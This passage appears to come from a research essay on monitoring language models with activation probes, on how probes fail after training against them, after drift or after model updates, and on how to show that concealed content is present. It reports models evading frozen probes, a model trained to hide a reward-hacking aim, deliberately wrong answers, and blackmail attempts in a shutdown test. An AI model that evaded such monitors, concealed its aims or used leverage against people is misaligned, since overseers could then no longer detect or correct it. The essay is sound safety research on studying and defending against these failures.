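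These figures come from testing the new probes on answers from the dataset, which the trained models read but did not write. They show that the models still represent the difference between harmful and benign text, but not that they represent it in the same way when producing harmful text themselves. In one example, a trained Llama turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the probe may have been responding only to the word.

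A smaller study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It used Gemma-3-1B, a model without safety training. Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe to 500 of the model's responses, which a separate text classifier had labeled as toxic or not. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic online comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. As a control, they ran the same fine-tuning without the probe.

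The penalty barely changed the model's behaviour, with 35% of its responses toxic compared with 38% in the control. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the control. Probes retrained afterwards reached 0.973, compared with 0.958 in the control. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training lowered the scores of both toxic and non-toxic responses but left their order mostly intact, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. They ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Toxicity is also easy for a new probe to find because it is plain from the text.

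Scores can shift like this even without training against the probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds at which probes flagged 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying models with publicly released updates. In the worst case, this false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 and fell by at least half in one, making that monitor more lenient than intended.

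Resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases from the first phase of the study. The reset needs no new labels, because the owner already has prompts known to be benign. A monitor can therefore perform badly even when nothing is hidden from it.

### When the probe's direction changes

Changing a probe's threshold can't help if its weights no longer pick out the concept. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the continuously updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from the original during training, so the old and new weights can be perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can still read the same concept. For example, if two coordinates of an activation both equal $Z$, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the second, and both always give the correct value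 of $Z$.

Large angles between probes can arise even when the network hasn't changed. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples from the same model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weights, which is an angle of about 76 degrees. The two studies fitted their probes differently, so the angles aren't strictly comparable, but the 90 degrees may partly reflect how loosely the data determine a probe's weights. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests old probes on distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. It concludes that a measured change in the representation doesn't by itself mean that a probe has stopped working. The overseer therefore has to test the probe to find out whether it still works.

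In other cases the old probe does stop working. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small transformers on 120,000 stories made from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object and so on. The template fixes each story's content, so Dingeto could check exactly what the activations encoded. Probes fitted at one point in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps.

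This is representation drift, and Dingeto corrected it without labels. Dingeto ran the same texts through both networks and fit an *affine map*, a matrix $A$ and a constant vector $b$, that turns each new activation $h'$ into an estimate of the old one, $Ah' + b$. Dingeto then applied the old probe to the estimate. With about 7,000 pairs of activations, this restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases, but only three involved a later version of the same network. The other six were pairs of networks trained from different random starting points.

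Applying an affine correction and then the old linear probe is equivalent to applying a different linear probe to the new activations, as with the linear map between two networks' final activations. So if the correction makes the old probe work again, that different probe works equally well, and the concept was never hidden from linear probes as a class.

However, when Dingeto tested simpler corrections on three of the pairs, rotation alone recovered only about half the lost accuracy. Nearly full recovery needed a further change along 16 to 64 independent directions. Only one of these three pairs was a network and a later version of it, so the exact figures may not describe drift in general.

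Drift also happens in larger models after ordinary updates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze linear probes for four concepts on models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Storing the models' weights less precisely lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests, but fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. New probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the loss in the 42 tests where Duan tried them.

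Duan's label-free correction also repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. But for the most fragile monitor, which detects personal information, the recovery was nearly complete.

Even a good correction may leave the threshold wrong. When Shire and Kim fitted a correction of this kind by regression, AUROC held up, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. An overseer who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

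### When a new probe fails too

Dingeto's study also tested a method of explaining activations in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Dingeto trained the original network to bring its activations closer to the rebuilt versions. At every training strength tested, the original probes could no longer read the contents of the story's slots, and neither could freshly trained probes. The network's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, did not change.

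Dingeto calls this *representation collapse* and concludes that the information was gone. This is plausible because a description keeps only part of what an activation contains, so pulling the activation towards the version rebuilt from that description shrinks everything the description leaves out. But the probes were linear, so they could have missed information encoded nonlinearly, for example as the product of two signs. Information missing from one activation may also still be elsewhere in the network. A transformer can use earlier words in the story, which may be why its predictions did not get worse.

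New probes can also lose a concept during ordinary training. In another experiment, Dingeto gave a language model with 160 million parameters some extra linear outputs, and trained it so that its activations recorded which of 64 common words had recently appeared. New probes could then read this with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto removed the extra outputs, went on training the model only to predict text, and fitted new probes at each stage:

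| Further training steps | With extra outputs at first | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 |

Most of the advantage disappeared within 250 steps, although the training had nothing to do with probes. Here too it is hard to say that the model hid anything, because changing the relevant activation barely affected its behaviour, which suggests it had probably never used this record of words. On the causal view, leaving out a variable that the network doesn't use doesn't make an explanation false.

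Sometimes a retrained probe does badly because of how the overseer trained the model. Wehner and Fritz also tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. The original model wrote five responses to each comment, and they trained it to prefer the least toxic to the most toxic. Retrained probes had an AUROC of 0.770 when a text classifier ranked the responses, 0.926 when a single probe ranked them, and 0.992 when the average of ten probes was used.

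Their explanation is that ranking by probe gives the model an incentive to keep the features that the probe reads. But a linear probe could probably score higher than 0.770 on that model, because older held-out probes, also linear, still scored 0.866. A shortage of toxic examples may partly explain the lower score. Only 11% of the trained model's responses were toxic, so 500 responses would contain about 55 toxic ones.

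The comparison also provides little evidence about training against a probe, because the probe ranked the responses using the original model's activations, as in Goodfire's method, which uses a frozen copy of the model.

### Miscalibrated, hidden or gone

We can sort these failures with three nested classes of monitors. Let $\mathcal{V}_0$ contain only the frozen probe and constant guesses, let $\mathcal{V}$ contain every probe of the same kind that the overseer could fit, and let $\mathcal{W}$ contain much more powerful monitors as well. A larger class can always do at least as well as a smaller one inside it, so

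$$I_{\mathcal{V}_0}(h \to Z) \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{W}}(h \to Z)$$

Once the frozen probe has failed, only three patterns are possible:

| | Frozen probe | Best new probe of the same kind | Much more powerful monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated monitor | fails | works | works |
| Content hidden from the monitor class | fails | fails | works |
| Content no longer present | fails | fails | fails |

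The first row covers the frozen probes that missed harmful answers, the probes that drifted in Dingeto's and Duan's experiments, and the thresholds that Shire and Kim had to reset. Collapse belongs in one of the other two rows. Dingeto's account of the mechanism fits the last row better, but linear probes can't distinguish the two.

In the last row, "no longer present" can only mean that no monitor anyone could build recovers the content from that activation. A stricter reading would rarely apply because, as Pimentel and colleagues argued, a monitor with unlimited computing power could usually recover the content.

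None of the three studies found a clear example for the middle row, in which new linear probes fail and a stronger monitor succeeds. On the monitor-class view, this row best fits the word "concealment". The example of the two signs shows that a network can encode information this way, and the theorem of Christiano and colleagues shows that encodings far harder to detect exist. The studies suggest only that the kinds of training tested didn't produce them. The largest model had 14 billion parameters and trained for 30 steps, with a penalty that kept its answers to ordinary requests close to the original. Longer training, a weaker penalty or a much larger model might give a different result.

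The high AUROCs of linear probes after training against probes suggest that small neural networks would also work as monitors, given enough data to train them. But if linear probes fail, stronger monitors might still work. Neither a success nor a failure carries over to concepts or layers that nobody tested. In the retrained regime, for instance, harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers, though it remained about as easy to read at the best layer.

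### The overseer who has only the frozen probe

One could object that all of this describes laboratory conditions, whereas companies, as Duan points out, routinely change deployed models while the monitor stays frozen. If a frozen probe is used to block answers, flawed code will get past it whether or not someone could have trained a better one. The overseer may not know a new probe is needed, because fewer alerts look like an improvement.

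Refitting also requires access to the new model's activations and a set of examples with trustworthy labels, which an overseer may not have. Labeling was fairly easy in the harmfulness experiments, because people can judge whether a text is harmful, and the label remains correct when the model changes. It is much harder to label whether a model believes what it writes, since the answer may change with the model. A new probe trained on wrong labels could appear accurate while measuring something else.

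The repairs that need no labels don't fully remove this problem. Realignment requires a trustworthy copy of the old network or a record of its activations. A map fitted to ordinary text may fit well on average but still be inaccurate on the rare inputs that matter most. Resetting a threshold on benign prompts controls false alarms, but, as Shire and Kim note, measuring how many harmful prompts the probe now misses requires labelled harmful prompts.

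The objection is right about the danger, but it doesn't show that every failure of a frozen probe is concealment. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is as dangerous as one that somebody has disabled, but we would still want to distinguish the two. Testing whether a new probe works can't make this distinction, because new probes worked both after Duan's ordinary updates and after training that directly rewarded low scores on a frozen probe. Only the training that rewarded low scores meets the selection criterion. On the monitor-class view, neither case counts as concealment, provided that the overseer can actually refit the probe.

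The claim should include that proviso. A developer who refits probes after every update has a larger class of monitors than a customer who receives one fixed probe and can't inspect the activations. The customer can fairly say that the probe no longer detects flawed code. The stronger claim that the network hides flawed code needs evidence that new probes fail as well. If probes can fall to near chance within 1,500 training steps, as Dingeto's did, a developer who refits once a year may also spend most of the year relying on a probe that no longer works.

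## How to establish that the hidden content is there

Anyone who calls an activation obfuscated needs evidence that the concept is present. That evidence has to come from somewhere other than the monitor in question, because the monitor's low score would be correct if the concept were absent.

Evidence that the hidden content is there usually comes from the text. Bailey and colleagues' definition relies on it, and so did the experiments on retrained probes, whose labels came from sources such as text classifiers and story templates. The definition of concealment in activations therefore depends on a simpler definition of toxic, harmful or flawed text, and any errors in applying that simpler definition carry over to judgments about concealment.

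These errors can be large. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers contain flawed code, and a perfect probe flags exactly those 100. A judge who reads the answers also finds all 100 but wrongly marks 1% of the 9,900 sound answers as flawed, which adds 99. By the judge's labels, the probe misses 99 of 199 flawed answers, and the network seems to be hiding about half of its flaws. The opposite error, in which the judge and the probe overlook the same kind of flaw, is harder to notice because the probe then appears to miss nothing.

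A label that is correct for the text may be wrong for the activation. A network can write code with a security hole without representing that the hole is there, just as a programmer can write one without noticing. If the probe is supposed to detect whether the network represents the hole, a low score is then correct. An experimenter who counts it as a miss has labelled the activation by what is in the code instead of by what the network represents.

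### When the text shows nothing either

In most of the experiments so far, the behaviour is visible in the text and only the activation monitor misses it. Anyone can check for it by running the flawed code or reading the harmful answer, so the label is about as reliable as the reader's judgement.

Presence is much harder to establish when neither the text nor the monitor shows the content, as when a model knows something it doesn't say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. Its *predictor* takes a camera's view of the vault and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI looks for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. A plan too complicated for people to follow might end with the diamond stolen and the camera altered so that it still shows a diamond. To predict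 that video correctly, the predictor must take the tampering into account, so in some sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

An obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about the vault. People can answer reliably only about situations they understand, so the training data must come from those situations. Two different reporters would do equally well on such data. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the plan and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

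| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | it is safe | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | it is gone | no | no |
| A robber takes it after obvious tampering | it is gone | no | no |
| A robber takes it after undetectable tampering | it is safe | no | yes |

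The reporters give different answers only when people can't detect the tampering, and people can't label those cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the reporters training would produce. If people sometimes make mistakes in the training data, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

This thought experiment makes deliberately simple assumptions, but a probe trained on human labels has the same weakness. Suppose the people who label code overlook a subtle kind of security hole. A probe trained on their labels may learn to detect the flaws that people notice, and so give the subtle holes low scores. Neither further tests nor a refitted probe would reveal the problem if they used labels from the same people.

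### Why labels for deception are hard to obtain

The location of a diamond is a fact about the outside world, but labelling an example as deceptive requires a judgement about what the model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

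It can be hard to tell a strategy from a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then go out to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a loan model much like the one described earlier. The model could have planned to get its slanted summaries past the monitor, but they think it more likely that training gave it a habit of describing some people more harshly.

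Role-play is another difficulty. In one item from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that it was, which MASK counts as a lie, but it wrote the answer as fiction, describing the agent's posture and voice. A novelist who writes such a scene isn't lying to anyone. Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and three found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so their responses don't show how they interpret such prompts while answering them.

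A model may also give a wrong answer as a compromise. In an early version of another test, a user asks a biology question and says that a correct answer will help build a weapon. The model is supposed to reply with only a letter. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user is unlikely to have admitted this, although a weak model might try to deceive and do it badly.

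Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Researchers often find out what a model believes in one conversation and call it deceptive if it says the opposite in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed, in which case its claim was honest.

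Each of these ambiguities could be an innocent explanation for a low score on a deception probe. The network may intend to deceive and the probe may miss it, or the network may have no such intention. An experimenter who labels every false statement as deception will count both cases as obfuscated activations.

Smith and colleagues assess five ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, which are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they still have to find out what the model believes. They could also take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works well when the model states that it means to deceive, as in the most sophisticated examples known in 2025. But deception that the model doesn't write down would be labeled "honest", so these labels can't test whether a monitor detects it.

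A third option is to implant a belief by training a model on invented documents in which the belief is true. Researchers then have to check that the model holds the belief, using the same methods they would use on any model, and sometimes it doesn't. They could instead study agents that act on their beliefs in realistic tasks, although realistic behaviour has more rival explanations. Or they could hope that a detector trained on simple cases also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can check whether it does without the missing examples, but they don't claim that it will fail.

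Researchers who study concealment have an easier task than those who want to detect deception, because they can choose a concept that someone can check, such as a security hole. The results may not carry over to deception, but the researchers would at least know when they had missed something that was there.

### What a model does

Evidence from outputs can come from answers other than the one the monitor scored. Smith and colleagues mention models that other researchers trained to believe the user is a particular gender and not to reveal this belief. The belief still affects how the models behave, so an experimenter can detect it even if they never state it. In general, if a model's answers to other questions vary with a fact that it won't state, the network must have information about that fact.

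This is probably the best evidence available for silent knowledge, because it doesn't depend on reading activations. But it concerns the whole network, so it doesn't show that the activation a monitor reads contains the information. For example, a monitor of layer 20 has missed nothing if the network doesn't compute the fact until layer 30.

### What happens when someone changes the activation

Intervening on an activation can help show where the content is. As with the interchange interventions described earlier, the output has to change in the way an explanation predicts, and more than one explanation may pass. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. A reporter could earn the reward by using that state as a random seed, a number that settles an arbitrary choice, to pick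 one of the situations consistent with the video and describe it. Its answers would change whenever the state changed, but they wouldn't report what the predictor knew. Showing that a particular edit produces a particular new answer is therefore stronger evidence than showing only that an activation affects the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of the stronger kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave Anthropic's Claude models questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in two of the models and 54% in a smaller one. These results are hard to explain unless the activations contained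 the middle step.

### What a model can be brought to report

The simplest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it. Smith and colleagues think this is often enough if the answers stay consistent when the question is rephrased, but it may fail when a model is sustaining a lie. Sincere answers can also be wrong. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

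Gurnee and colleagues found the directions for "spider" and "ant" with a method that looks for what a model is ready to say, without asking it. They call this method the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation at position $t$ would alter the final activation at the same or a later position $t'$. The average runs over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, across many contexts, make the model more likely to say at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call such content *verbalizable*.

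Training on labels could reward a human simulator for repeating what people believe. The lens is not trained on labels, so it gets no such reward. But the model itself may tend to output what people would say, and the lens would show that tendency.

The researchers also tested whether this part of the activation affects the model's reports more than the rest does. They split the activation's representation of a concept into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet when the model had to name something it had thought of, swapping the lens part put the new item among its five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

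That is good evidence that the lens finds content the model can report, but two further experiments show that it doesn't find all the content the model uses. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in a language that the text never named, and the researchers swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another. In the other, the model read lines of text of a certain width, and the researchers swapped the directions for the numbers. The table gives the usual result for each task.

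| Task | Did the lens show the language or the number? | Did the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | yes | yes |
| Name an author who wrote in that language | yes | yes |
| Continue the passage | yes | no |
| Say whether the passage switches language | yes | no |
| State the number of characters in a line | yes | yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | yes | yes |
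| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right width | no | no |

After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author, but it kept writing in Spanish, so it must have had another record of the language that the swap didn't change. The line-breaking task is more troubling for an overseer because it shows that a concept can be in use and reportable on request without appearing in the lens. The model needed the width to break its lines correctly and could give it when asked, but the lens showed no number while the model was just writing.

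For silent knowledge, the most convincing test used a model that other researchers had trained to cater to the biases of the systems that scored it, and to conceal this aim. On ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens as the model began its answer. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. Because the evidence for the aim came from the model's training, the test was an independent check on the lens. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from a list dominated by words such as "assistant" and "chat".

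The audits of ordinary models are harder to interpret because nobody implanted anything. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13, and the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. This is evidence that the model had recognised the test and that this affected its behaviour. The word "leverage" is weaker evidence of a plan, since it also describes the content of the emails.

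The lens's list of tokens doesn't show how the concepts fit together, such as who is deceiving whom. Concepts without a one-token name may not appear clearly, and readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, and note that a well-practised bad habit might bypass it, as line-breaking did. An overseer has good reason to suspect a probe that misses a concept the lens shows, but learns little when the lens shows nothing. Because the lens also monitors activations, its evidence is independent of the probe but not of monitors in general.

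### Does an activation have a content of its own?

A disagreement about what there is to find underlies these practical difficulties. One side holds that an activation has a definite content whether or not any monitor can read it. Some philosophers say something similar about belief: to believe a proposition, a system must have an internal structure that expresses it, such as a sentence in a language of thought. On this view, whether the concept is present is a fact about the network, and outputs, interventions and reports are more or less reliable ways to discover it. If so, an activation could conceal something from every monitor anyone ever builds.

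Shannon information doesn't depend on an observer, but Pimentel and colleagues argued that by this measure nearly everything in the sentence would count as present in the activation. A better defense of this view would appeal to what later layers do with the activation. The model that broke its lines correctly was using their width even though the lens showed no number, which suggests that how a network uses an activation can determine its content independently of an overseer's tools.

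Smith and colleagues instead follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. An explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief, but it isn't necessary. For example, a chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without representing it internally, because the program chooses each move through a separate search. In the extreme case, a model could be an enormous table of stored answers. Readers might reasonably classify some of the answers as deceptive, but no pattern in the storage would distinguish them from the rest.

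Such a table is a problem for the definition of obfuscation. The deception is clearly present in the output, so a low score from a monitor of the table's internals would count as obfuscated, even though the internals contained nothing for the monitor to miss. To exclude this case, the definition has to require evidence that the content is in the activation as well as in the text. An intervention can supply that evidence, whereas an output label only shows that the content is in the text.

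On the second view, some questions about content may also have no answer. A person who has left a keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Similarly, "the code has a hole" and "a reviewer would object to this code" might predict a network's behaviour equally well in every test. There would then be no further fact about which of them its activation represents, and a probe for either one could be neither right nor wrong. If this is correct, anyone who claims concealment has to name the test that establishes that the content is present, as well as the monitors that fail to detect it, and a different test may give a different result.

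The two views give the same result for flawed code that anyone can run, provided that an intervention shows that the activation carries the flaw, but they give different results for the diamond. If an activation's content does not depend on the monitor, the predictor's state has one correct translation, and the human simulator gets it wrong even if nobody ever finds out. On the other view, the correct translation is whichever best predicts what the system does, so two translations that predict equally well are equally correct. Whether the diamond is in the vault does not depend on which view is right, so an overseer who can choose what to monitor for should prefer facts about the world to facts about what the model believes.
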